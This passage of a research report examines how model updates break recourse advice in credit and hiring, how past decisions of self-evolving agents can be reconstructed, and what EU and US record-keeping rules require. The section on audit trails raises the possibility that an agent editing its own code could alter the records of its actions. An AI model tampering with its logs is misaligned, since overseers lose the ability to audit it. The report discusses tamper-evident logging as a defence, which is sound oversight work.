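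| Type of model | Bail decisions, 1978 to 1980 | School grades, Jordan to Kuwait | German loans, before and after data corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 1% | 76% | 37% |
| Boosted trees | 0.5% | 57% | 24% |
| Small neural network | 91% | 50% | No advice found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

No type of model gave advice that reliably survived an update on all three data sets. High accuracy was not a sign that advice would last, since both logistic regression models on the bail data were about 95 percent accurate and almost all the advice failed. The school results are the least informative about lending, because they covered only about 250 pupils and few lenders would update a model by moving it to another country.

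In a second experiment on the German loans, reported in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021), 46 percent of the advice failed, compared with 4 percent in the first. Both experiments used logistic regression, the same data corrections and a search for the nearest counterfactual, but they split the data and set up the search differently. A lender therefore has to measure its own failure rate rather than take it from published work.

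Advice can fail even when the lender has learned nothing new about borrowers. For each dataset in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) trained 100 further neural networks, each with one person removed from the training data, and another 100 with different random numbers at the start of training. With one common search method, removing one person invalidated an average of 41 percent of the advice on the German loans and 30 percent on Taiwanese credit card data. Changing the random numbers invalidated 56 and 78 percent, respectively. The highest figure for any method, 94 percent, came from medical data on seizures. A lender might not consider such a retrained network a new version.

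All these experiments test one update at a time, but an applicant may need a year to follow the advice she gets. If a lender updated its model every month and each update invalidated 5 percent of the advice that still worked, 46 percent of the original advice would have failed after twelve months. Real updates are not independent like this, but the calculation shows why the frequency of updates matters.

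In *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026) studied models that learn continuously from a stream of artificial data. Counterfactual explanations, which advise a person what to change to be accepted, quickly stopped working as the models changed, even when they came from a method designed to withstand an update. The researchers propose repairing the advice with software that checks, after every ten new cases, whether each piece still works by a comfortable margin. If it doesn't, the software moves it a small step towards acceptance while keeping it close to the person's real data. With the settings they chose, more than 99 percent of the repaired advice worked at the end of the stream.

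Repairing existing advice is cheaper for the company than working out new advice each time, but an applicant who has spent six months saving towards one target may still learn that the target has changed. Repair is most useful if the company tells people about each change and the changes are small enough that what they have already done still counts.

### Adding a safety margin

A company can instead give advice that leaves room for the model to change. For a linear model with a fixed pass mark, it can calculate exactly how much room is needed. Write w for the list of weights, x′ for the facts the applicant would have after following the advice, and w·x′ for her new score, which multiplies each weight by the matching fact and adds up the results. If an update changes the weights by δ, her score becomes

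(w + δ)·x′ = w·x′ + δ·x′

The size of a list of numbers, written with bars, is the square root of the sum of their squares. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), δ·x′ is never lower than −|δ| × |x′|, and it reaches that value when δ points in exactly the opposite direction to x′. So the advice survives every change in the weights of size e or less if

w·x′ − pass mark ≥ e × |x′|

This example uses e = 0.2 and version 1, whose weights are 2, 1 and −3. If the applicant only clears the missed payment, her facts are 3, 4 and 0, which have size 5. She needs a margin of 0.2 × 5 = 1 point but has none, because she scores exactly the 10 points needed to pass. The worst update of size 0.2 would lower her score to 9, and she would fail. If she also raises her income to 36,000 euros, her facts are 3.6, 4 and 0, with size 5.38. She then scores 11.2, a margin of 1.2 points, and needs only 1.08. The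 worst update would lower the weight on income to about 1.87 and the weight on years to about 0.85, and she would still pass with about 10.1.

To follow the safer advice, she would have to earn 6,000 euros a year more than version 1 required. The advice also explains the refusal less well, because it doesn't show that the missed payment alone made the difference. A lender should therefore tell her both what would have been enough and what would probably still be enough after an update.

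The margin protects only against small updates. From version 1 to version 3, the weights changed by 2, 0 and 1, a change of size 2.24, and the pass mark rose by 7. Even with a fixed pass mark, no income would be high enough to guarantee her a pass after every change of that size, because such a change could reduce the weight on income to zero. The safer advice works under version 3, where it scores 18.4, but only because that version gives income more weight. The lender also has to choose e before it knows the next version. The result depends on the units too, since the formula treats a change of 0.2 points per 10,000 euros as equal to a change of 0.2 points per year.

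### What safer advice costs

Rawal and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that cheaper advice is more likely to fail. They also derived a formula for a linear model that becomes stricter without changing the relative importance of its factors. If the boundary between refusal and approval moves by a distance d, and the advice lands an average distance m beyond the old boundary, the share that fails is

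1 − e^(−d/m)

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. When the boundary moves by as much as the average margin, 63 percent of the advice fails. The formula assumes that the search for advice is equally likely to stop at every step. The usual search makes m as small as it can, because it looks for the cheapest change.

Upadhyay and colleagues built a method called ROAR to counter this tendency. It finds the change in the model's weights, within a set limit, that would most damage the current advice. It then adjusts the advice to withstand that change, and repeats both steps until the result settles. Cost in the table below is the total change a person has to make, measured after putting the factors on a common scale. The model is logistic regression.

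| Update | Ordinary advice: cost | Still works | ROAR: cost | Still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans, corrected data | 1.02 | 54% | 3.13 | 94% |
| Californian small business loans, different period | 3.57 | 31% | 3.14 | 98% |
| Portuguese pupils, different school | 8.37 | 29% | 10.88 | 67% |

On the German loans, people would have had to make about three times as much change. On the business loans, ROAR's advice required slightly less change than the ordinary search's. Another method's advice required less than half as much, but only 16 percent of it still worked after the update. The results were less reassuring for a neural network on the German loans. After the update, 72 percent of ROAR's advice still worked, but 22 percent had not worked even on the original model, because ROAR relies on a linear approximation of the network.

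*Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) is more critical of ROAR. It reports that ROAR's advice required changes up to 30 times as large as those from the paper's own method, and altered at least half of the factors. For a neural network, the average change could exceed the distance between the two most different people in the data. The paper's method is designed for people who follow advice imperfectly, not for models that change, so the comparison does not show that changes a thirtieth as large would still work after a model update, but lasting advice is no help if nobody can follow it.

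With neural networks, advice that asks for a larger change is not reliably more likely to hold after an update. The boundary between approval and refusal can bend, so a person who moves further from one part of it may come closer to another. Black and colleagues found that the size of the change explained between 1 and 17 percent of the variation in how often advice failed. Their method looks for inputs where the network is confident and its output changes slowly. On the German loans, it reduced failures after retraining with different random numbers from 56 to 7 percent, while the average size of the change rose from 1.33 to 3.40. On a set of US home equity loans, failures fell from 43 percent to zero, but the changes were about seven times as large.

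### Updates caused by other people's choices

The GDPR lets people ask a company to delete their data, and some legal scholars argue that a model trained on deleted data may then be unlawful to use. If the company retrains the model without the deleted data, the advice it gave to others may no longer work. Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* that, for linear regression, removing one person's data changes the score of someone who has followed the advice by at most the size of her input vector times the largest possible change in the weights. The safety margin above uses the same bound.

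Removing a person's data changes the model's weights most when that person is unusual and the model predicts them poorly. When the researchers picked such people from data on law students and home equity borrowers, a handful of deletions invalidated up to 95 percent of the advice, though the paper gives the number of deletions as one, two and five in different places. Random deletions did far less damage, and real requests are probably closer to random than to the worst case. A company that has promised lasting advice still has a problem, because it cannot refuse a valid deletion request to keep that promise. *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation and the Right to be Forgotten* (2023) presents a method for finding advice that survives such deletions.

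People who follow advice can also cause it to stop working. Suppose many applicants clear a missed payment just before reapplying and then default as often as before. When the lender retrains its model, the new model will give a clean record less weight, and it will refuse later applicants who do the same. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) defines a standard under which a model retrained on people who followed the advice, however many there are, must still accept anyone the old model would have accepted once they had followed the advice. Advice that makes people better borrowers is more likely to meet this standard than advice that only improves their score.

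### When the reasons change but the decisions do not

An update can leave nearly every decision the same and still change the reasons. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, used 24 datasets to compare pairs of models that made the same predictions. In 35 percent of the comparisons, the two models' SHAP rankings of the factors differed substantially. The rankings were mostly similar for models of the same type, but often differed between tree-based and linear models. In one case, both types rated a defendant as high-risk, but the tree-based model put most weight on prior convictions and the linear model on age.

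One cause is that a tree-based model can learn that two factors matter only in combination, which a linear model cannot represent. More data will not remove that difference. It matters when a different type of model comes out best in a lender's regular comparison, as happened with the vehicle loans in Amed and colleagues' trials. An applicant refused both before and after the switch could get two different main reasons, and both would be correct.

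Factors that rise and fall together cause a similar problem within one type of model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives the example of income and the ratio of debt to income. Because the two carry much of the same information, a model may rely more on income after one round of training and more on the ratio after the next. A ranking of factors by importance would have to change as well to remain faithful to the model, so it would not be stable. The paper proves that no ranking for a single model can be faithful, stable and complete when factors are correlated. It proposes averaging over many models and reporting such factors as tied.

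Averaging explanations over several models would give applicants steadier reasons, but it fits poorly with Regulation B, which requires the reasons to describe the factors "actually considered or scored". An average that includes models the lender did not use could misstate those factors. Averaging would fit the rule better if the lender also used the averaged models to make the decision.

The strongest reasons in credit models may be fairly stable. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, the customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 of 100 models and second in the other four. However, one record of past repayment took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. *CredWise* (2026) found almost the same ranking for loans made in 2017 and 2018, with the same top five factors, although the borrowers' data had changed. But it appears to use one model for both years, so it provides little evidence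 about updates. Both studies also rank factors across all borrowers, and an individual's reasons can change while the overall ranking stays the same.

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, used payment data and a fraud detector to test whether a company can keep using explanations from an old model after retraining. Ozechi replaced the five factors that an explanation ranked highest with typical values and measured how far the detector's score moved. Replacing the factors from old explanations moved the new model's score 72 to 77 percent as far as replacing those from fresh explanations, and about 15 times as far as replacing five random factors. The gap between old and fresh explanations did not widen over four successive periods. An old explanation was therefore a fair guide to the new model but not an accurate account of it. The evidence comes from one dataset, one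 detector and one method, but it counts against reusing an old template of reasons for new decisions.

Trying to hold the reasons constant risks preserving bad ones. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) studies image classifiers that learn new categories in batches. Such a classifier can go on identifying birds correctly while its attention moves from the beak to the leaves in the background. Some earlier methods prevent this by making the updated model attend to whatever the old one did, which also preserves the old model's mistakes. Elisha and colleagues instead tie the model to named parts, such as a curved beak, chosen without reference to any version of the model. The explanations then matched the marked parts of birds more closely. A lender that judged each new credit model by whether it gave the same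 reasons as the last could likewise preserve a bad reason.

Sometimes an update changes the decision too, even though the new model is no more accurate. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites Black, Raghavan and Barocas's phrase "crisis of justifiability" for cases in which one model refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would approve. An applicant who learns of this may accept that the lender's explanation was true and still ask why that model should have decided her case.

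### Whether a company has to honour old advice

None of the EU and US laws described so far expressly requires a company to honour advice it gave under an old version of its model, and most do not require it to give advice at all. The right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is meant to let a person understand and contest a decision already made. A counterfactual such as "you would have passed without the missed payment" describes that decision and does not promise that a later application will pass.

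A duty to honour earlier explanations also faces practical objections. If the lender had to approve the applicant on her old terms, it might refuse someone else with the same finances on the same day. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive allows a loan only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay, and a lender that has just replaced its model because the predictions were getting worse may not want to rely on the old model. Companies might also give vaguer explanations to avoid being held to them.

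The case for a duty is that people who act on a company's advice may bear real costs, which is why Rawal and colleagues call it critical that the company can honour what it has told them. The company is also better placed to carry the risk, because it decides when to update and can test old advice on the new version first. If it writes "clear this payment and you will qualify" while preparing to replace the model, the applicant could argue that it misled her. EU law prohibits misleading commercial practices towards consumers, and US law prohibits deceptive practices in consumer finance. She might also cite the GDPR's requirement that companies process personal data fairly.

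These arguments support a duty to be candid more strongly than a duty to lend. A company that gives advice should say that its criteria may change and, if it can, how long the advice is likely to hold. If it wants people to rely on that advice, it can make the time-limited promise that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested.

The applicant with the wrong entry has a much stronger claim. She is asking only for the correct decision she should have received the first time, not for special terms next time. Article 22 of the GDPR lets her contest a solely automated refusal but does not specify which version of the model the lender must use to reconsider it. Using version 3 would make her bear the consequences of an error that was not hers, so version 1 is the fairer choice. The lender could object that it should not lend today on outdated criteria. Even then, the result under version 1 would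 matter to any claim for compensation.

### What would settle the question

Lenders could measure how long their advice stays valid from their own records. Before releasing a new version, a lender could take the past year's refused applications, change each one as the refusal letter suggested, and count how many the new version would accept. It should report the results separately for people who needed a small change and those who needed a large one. It should also separate them by type of advice, since advice about income and advice about missed payments may have very different results. Supervisors could then compare lenders that update monthly with those that update once a year.

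That would still not show what happens to real applicants. The experiments above change numbers in a dataset, on the assumption that people follow the advice exactly. To know how much harm failed advice does, researchers would need lenders' records of who reapplied, what had changed and whether the new version refused them for a different reason. From the same records, a lender could work out what a promise would cost by checking how many people qualified only under the old version and, if it approved some of them, how many repaid.

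Courts or regulators still need to clarify whether a statement such as "you would have passed" can give rise to a legal claim if the company knew it was about to change the model. They also need to clarify which version of the model a company must use when someone successfully contests an old decision.

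## Whether a past decision can be reconstructed when the system rewrites itself

A lender can easily keep every version of a short credit formula and recalculate an old decision with the right one. This is much harder with an agent that revises its own memory and calls a language model on a vendor's servers. The company using the agent can usually keep a good record of a decision but often cannot run it again. The record may be enough to tell a job candidate why the agent ranked her low, but someone has to run the old system on changed facts to find out whether another year of experience would have helped her. EU and US record-keeping rules do not expressly require companies to be able to rerun a decision this way, and some let companies delete their records while people can still ask for reasons or sue.

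### What a company has to keep

To rerun version 1 of the small credit model, the lender needs the applicant's three facts, the three weights and the pass mark. Suppose instead that a hiring assistant built on a language model ranked a candidate in March. To rerun that ranking, the employer would need:

- her CV and the job advertisement, exactly as the assistant received them;
- the model's weights, and the software and type of hardware that ran them;
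- the standing prompt, the settings, and the assistant's permissions;
- any documents the assistant retrieved;
- its memory, and the index it uses to search that memory;
- the version of each tool it called, and what each tool returned;
- any random choices, or the starting number (the seed) that generated them;
- the code that turned the model's text into a rank.

Saved records can omit or misstate details needed to reconstruct a decision. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed almost 3,000 recorded runs of agents that handled invented compliance alerts and data problems. When the software could not find a valid decision in the model's text, it entered a default, such as "investigate". The records do not show which decisions were defaults, so anyone explaining one later could look for the model's reasons for a choice the model never made. Some logs also wrongly recorded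 a temperature of zero when the software had not sent that setting. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words.

### Snapshots and logs of updates

A company can save a full snapshot whenever the system changes. Alternatively, it can save one starting version and a log of every later change, then reapply the changes in order up to the moment of the decision.

Suppose version 1 adjusts its own weights as it learns. It starts with weights of 2 for income, 1 for years at an address and −3 for missed payments. The first update raises the income weight to 2.1, and the second lowers the weight for years to 0.8. The applicant with an income of 30,000 euros, four years at her address and one missed payment then scores 6.3 + 3.2 − 3 = 6.5. If the log has lost the second update, the lender will calculate 7.3 instead, and will get the weight for years wrong in every later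 version too. The lender can limit the damage by saving a full snapshot every week, say, and replaying only the changes since the last one.

This works well if the log contains the changes themselves. If it contains only the cases the model learned from, the lender has to repeat the training and get exactly the same result. That is hard to do. Black and colleagues found that changing only the random numbers at the start of training could invalidate most of a network's advice. The lender would also have to keep other borrowers' data.

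*The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes rebuilding an agent's state from a log of events. During a replay, the software reuses the language model's recorded answers instead of calling the model again. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out when this kind of replay is reliable. The model itself need not give the same answer twice, but the code and settings must be unchanged, and the steps between model calls must always give the same result from the same state. The log must contain every outside response that affected the agent, and the software must check that each stored answer belongs to the request it is used for.

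Such a replay shows what the agent did, but not what it would have done with a different CV, because the log contains only the answers recorded during the original run. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that separates these two uses. Its read-only modes work on any recording, but the mode that substitutes a different answer and reruns the remaining steps is still experimental.

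Storing full snapshots is cheap for credit models but expensive for large language models. The table gives rough estimates for three years, based on a million credit decisions a year, a one-megabyte tree-based model, and a language model with 235 billion parameters stored at two bytes each.

| System | One copy | How often it changes | Three years of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (three weights and a pass mark) | 32 bytes | After every decision | 96 megabytes |
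| Model of 1,000 small decision trees | 1 megabyte | Monthly | 36 megabytes |
| Large language model, all weights change | 470 gigabytes | Daily | 515 terabytes |
| The same model, 1 percent of weights change | 470 gigabytes, then 4.7 per update | Daily | 5.6 terabytes |

At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing the 515 terabytes would cost about 10,000 dollars a month by the end of the third year. A large bank could afford that, and many companies could avoid most of the cost by updating only a small part of the model. But if the whole model changed after each of 10,000 daily decisions, full copies would take up 4.7 million gigabytes a day, and a log of changes would be the only realistic option.

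### How long companies must keep records

The legal periods differ in length, in what they cover and in when they start.

| Rule | What the company must keep | How long |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs that the provider or deployer controls | A period appropriate to the system's purpose, at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 18 | The provider's technical documentation and related documents | 10 years from the system's release |
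| Regulation B | The application, the information used, the notice and the reasons | 25 months from the notice for consumers, usually 12 for businesses |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance | Three years from the decision for deployers, or from the record's creation for developers |
| GDPR, Article 15 | No particular record | No fixed period, and no deadline for the person's request |

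The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For recruitment tools, this and the Act's other high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications (roughly, unplanned changes that can require a new assessment) and help companies monitor the system. The listed purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person affected. The text in the European Commission's *Article 12* sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so a recruitment tool's log need not include the candidate's data or the version of the tool that ranked her.

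Even a detailed technical log may omit information needed to reconstruct a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions is not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from how they divide the work and whether anyone exercises oversight. In the earlier recruitment example, the tool's log would contain the candidate's rank but might not show where the recruiter stopped reading.

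The ten-year period in Article 18 is of limited use for reconstructing a past decision. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the provider to keep documents available to authorities but does not mention a copy of the model. The period runs from the system's release, so a decision made in the ninth year is covered for only one more year. The provider must also keep the technical documentation up to date, so it may describe the current system better than the one that made the decision.

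Regulation B requires more information about the individual applicant. But according to the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, a lender that decides mechanically can comply by keeping the information it entered into its system. The section does not mention the model or explicitly require the lender to keep its formula for refusing applications. By contrast, a lender that sends people pre-selected credit offers must keep the list of criteria it used to choose the recipients.

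Applicants can sue under ECOA for five years, according to the Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). A lender that refuses an applicant in January 2027 may discard her file in February 2029, almost three years before her time to sue runs out. It must keep the file longer only if it learns of an investigation or a lawsuit. If she sues after the file is gone, the notice she received may be the best remaining evidence of the lender's reasons.

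Colorado comes closest to requiring a history of the system, but its law requires version identifiers and changelogs only in developers' records. A deployer's records "may include" them, and the deployer must tell an affected person the version number only if the developer has supplied it.

### A request that arrives too late

Suppose an employer starts using a new recruitment tool in January 2028. In March the tool ranks a candidate 212th and the employer rejects her. The employer deletes the tool's log in October, seven months after the ranking. In November the candidate asks for an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, which sets no deadline for requests. By then the tool has adjusted to the recruiter accepting four years' experience instead of five.

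The employer may still have the applicant's CV, and the recruiter may remember reading only the first 50 applications. But nobody can tell her what rank she received or what lowered it. If the employer runs her CV again, it will get the ranking the system produces in November. The employer kept the log for longer than the six-month minimum before deleting it, so it can argue that the deletion was lawful.

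The candidate could reply that the log had to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which for a recruitment tool should include time for candidates to ask questions. That reading is reasonable, but the words "at least six months" suggest that six months can sometimes be enough. No court can have applied the provision yet. She could also rely on the GDPR if the decision was solely automated, and cite *Rijkeboer* against an employer that deleted the evidence early.

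If the employer had stored the rank and the main reasons with her application in March, which would have cost almost nothing for a page of text, she would at least get an answer.

### Old versions that contain other people's data

Keeping an agent's old memory can conflict with another person's right to have their data erased. Suppose the hiring assistant learned to accept four years' experience because the recruiter hired a man who had four, and the man later asks the employer to erase his data. If the employer deletes his data from the current memory and every snapshot, it may be unable to rerun later candidates' rankings that depended on what the assistant learned from him. If it keeps the snapshots, his data stays in an archive he cannot see.

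The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. These exceptions are strong once another candidate has challenged her ranking, and weaker if the employer only thinks that someone might. The AI Act does not override them, because its six-month minimum for keeping logs applies only where EU data protection law does not require otherwise.

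One technical answer is to remove personal data before saving records. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool for testing agents, does this because its recordings copy prompts, the agent's state and the information sent to tools. This makes sense for software tests but could destroy evidence that an affected person needs. If the recorder removed a candidate's graduation date, nobody could later show that the assistant had used it to estimate her age. The employer would do better to keep each candidate's data in her own file and store the learned rule ("this recruiter accepts four years") without naming the person it came from. The employer could then delete that person's data without losing the rule, and delete each candidate's file once her time to challenge the decision has passed.

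### Identical inputs, different outputs

Even a complete snapshot may not reproduce a language model's answer. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters. The temperature was zero, so the model always chose the most likely next token (a word or word fragment), but it still produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

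The same model can give different answers to the same input because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes requests in groups, and the size of the group affects the order of the additions. When the model rates two words almost equally, a tiny difference can change which one it picks, and the rest of the text follows from that word. A candidate's ranking could therefore depend on how many other customers were using the server.

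The laboratory fixed this by making the order of additions independent of the group's size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. The fix slowed processing on a smaller model, where a batch of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions. The hardware must also stay the same, since *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of processors can alter the answers.

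A company that runs its own model can avoid the problem. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed gave exactly the same answers when rerun. Companies that rent a model have less control. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different answers over time. OpenAI offers a seed and a "fingerprint" that helps customers track changes to its system, but the fingerprint cannot restore an earlier version. An employer whose tool used one of the GPT-4o versions that Microsoft retired in March 2026 could not rerun a February ranking through the same service in April, however good its own logs were.

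AI agents repeat their decisions more reliably than the steps that lead to them. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented compliance and data problems. On average, 95 percent of GPT's runs and 94 percent of Claude's gave the most common decision for their case. But only 52 percent of GPT's runs and 45 percent of Claude's followed the most common path, defined by the tools used, the information sent to them and the results. With three runs per case, the lowest possible figure is 33 percent.

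In one test case, Claude handled the same data problem three times and each time passed it to a human, using the same tools in the same order. In the first run it searched for earlier fixes and found nothing, but in the other two it searched with a slightly different phrase and found a record of 50 similar cases. If a company had kept only the first decision and reran the case to explain it, it could have cited 50 precedents that the agent had not seen when it made that decision. A rerun that reaches the same decision is therefore weak evidence of the original reasons, and the company also needs a record of the original run. The test used synthetic cases, so it does not show how often this would happen with loans or job applications.

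### Agents that rewrite themselves

Published self-evolving agents differ in what they change, and this affects how well a record can explain their decisions.

Changes to weights are the hardest to explain. SEAL, a 2025 method from researchers at MIT, lets a language model write its own training material and instructions for using it, then trains the model on that material. A company that saved every text the model wrote and every resulting set of weights could see what the model had been trained on before a decision, but not how much any one text had affected the result. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) makes the general point that people can read and compare changes to instructions, memory and code directly, whereas explaining why two sets of weights behave differently may take further experiments.

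The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its code but not its language model. It picks an agent from its archive, has the agent modify its own code, tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it works. An older idea, the Gödel machine, would have accepted a change only with a proof that it helped. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses test results instead, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine's score on a set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 percent. The paper also cites a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues that reached 78 percent on a different selection of problems.

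The archive is a good record of the agent's development. If a hiring tool worked this way, an investigator might see from the code that its 14th version had started to skip applicants with employment gaps. But if the code only asked a language model to "choose the strongest candidates", the archive would contain that instruction but not the model's reasons. The employer would also need the model's answers from the day of the decision, and would need the model itself to test other CVs.

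*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent, Live-SWE-Agent, that builds and revises its own tools while it works on a task. A daily snapshot would miss a tool that existed for only ten minutes, so the recorder would have to save each change as it happened.

*Autogenesis* (2026) describes a protocol that records an agent's changes to its prompts, tools, memory, environment and helper agents as numbered versions. In one spreadsheet example, the system kept its built-in agent unchanged, created a new one with the missing rules for adding up figures, and later revised a prompt. It ran checks before saving each change. An investigator could see which version was in force and why the system had changed it. However, the system accepted every update in the published examples, so they do not test whether it can restore an old version.

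LinkedIn uses a more cautious design. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes an agent that carries only short-term context from one conversation to the next. Any longer-term learning must be saved as a numbered version and pass tests before a gradual release, and the company can restore the previous version if something goes wrong. This makes it fairly easy to establish which prompts and knowledge the agent had on a given day. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that restoring an old version does not undo what the agent has already done. In hiring, for example, the job may have gone to someone else.

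None of these systems decides who gets a loan or a job. The research systems mostly write software, and LinkedIn's paper is about customer support, not its Hiring Assistant. In hiring, the self-evolving part already in use is memory, as in the Hiring Assistant. Memory is the easiest part to preserve, because much of it is text that takes little space. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* notes that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, can read and edit the memory it writes. This helps them supervise the agent, but after an edit they cannot tell from the memory what it relied on last month unless the software also kept the earlier text. For today's hiring tools, reconstructing a decision therefore depends more on vendors keeping this history and giving employers access to it than on solving open research problems.

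### Audit trails for agents

Several groups have proposed standard records for agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. The written reasoning may be incomplete, since language models often leave out what influenced them. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) deals with systems that block an agent's action if the evidence for it is incomplete. It cites two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. One proposes a common log format for agents, and the other proposes a "receipt" each time someone approves or declines an action or the agent carries one out. Companies do not have to follow either draft.

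A self-evolving agent that can edit its own code might also change the code that records its actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a US government cybersecurity centre has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with. A common method gives each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If anyone alters an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. This method reveals later changes, but it cannot show that an entry was true when written or that the agent recorded everything.

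To test the danger of missing entries, Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or all tool calls from the records of 48 agent runs. Repeated runs of the same case still agreed perfectly, because the same entries were missing from all of them. Checking for tools that the task required caught only half of the damaged records. Comparing each record with a second one, made separately when the tools finished, caught all of them. For decisions about people, an employer should therefore keep the main log and such a second record in separate systems and prevent the agent from changing either.

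Records also need to be well organised. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) gave a language model acting as auditor the records of 44 runs of a system that develops trading strategies. When the files were arranged by stage and linked, the auditor found all the evidence it was asked for, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. When the same files were unsorted, it found 43 percent of the evidence, and no decisions could be replayed. A company that saves everything in one large folder may therefore have kept its records and still be unable to answer a candidate. The replays reused a saved proposal from the model, so they do not show that the model would make the same proposal again.

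### Evidence that is still missing

These tests cover trading strategies, arithmetic and invented compliance cases, mostly over short periods. A more useful trial would spend six months running a hiring assistant that learns from recruiters, with its vendor replacing the underlying model at least once. The researchers would seal the reasons for a random sample of rankings on the day the assistant made them. A separate team would try to reconstruct those rankings from the stored records alone and work out what would have changed each one. The trial should report how many rankings and reasons the team got right, how much storage the records took and how much of other people's data they contained.

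Vendors could settle part of the question without a trial by stating how long they will keep a retired model available for reruns. If they say they will not keep it at all, employers will know they must work out any counterfactual explanation on the day of the decision.

Courts or regulators will have to settle whether six months is an appropriate period to keep the logs of a system whose decisions people can question much later, and whether a company that lawfully deleted its records has still breached its duty to explain.

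## When a changed system must be assessed again

A hiring tool that keeps learning can end up ranking candidates in ways its vendor never tested. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but it exempts changes the provider planned and assessed in advance. Providers of credit and hiring systems carry out these assessments themselves. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration approves similar plans for changes to medical devices, and bank supervisors expect lenders to recheck models that have changed materially. These rules can keep a changing system accurate, but a company can follow all of them and still be unable to explain why its system rejected someone.

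### The first assessment as a baseline

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III of the Act. These include requirements on training data, logging, transparency to deployers, human oversight and accuracy. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of credit and recruitment systems use "internal control", so no outside body takes part. The Commission can bring in outside assessors later.

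Article 3(23) uses this assessment as the baseline for judging later changes. A change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with Section 2 or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same deployer continues to use it.

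CERRE cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, under which a company reassessing a changed product does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. This weakens the argument that reassessment would seriously delay useful updates. It also limits the protection that reassessment offers, because the company that changes a hiring tool decides whether the change was substantial and then assesses the result itself.

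It is unclear when a change "affects" compliance. Suppose an update makes a credit model more accurate for older applicants. The update breaches nothing, but it affects compliance in the sense that the model now meets the accuracy requirement better. Recital 128 of the AI Act supports a strict reading, since it covers any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. The European Commission's *Blue Guide* is more lenient and treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. A sensible test would be whether the evidence from the first assessment still shows that the system complies. If it doesn't, the system would need to be tested again, even if the update improved it.

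### Changes planned in advance

The definition in Article 3(23) excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned. Article 43(4) adds an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider pre-determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Under Annex IV, that documentation must explain how the provider will keep the system compliant as it changes. According to the recital, the provider must also have assessed these changes.

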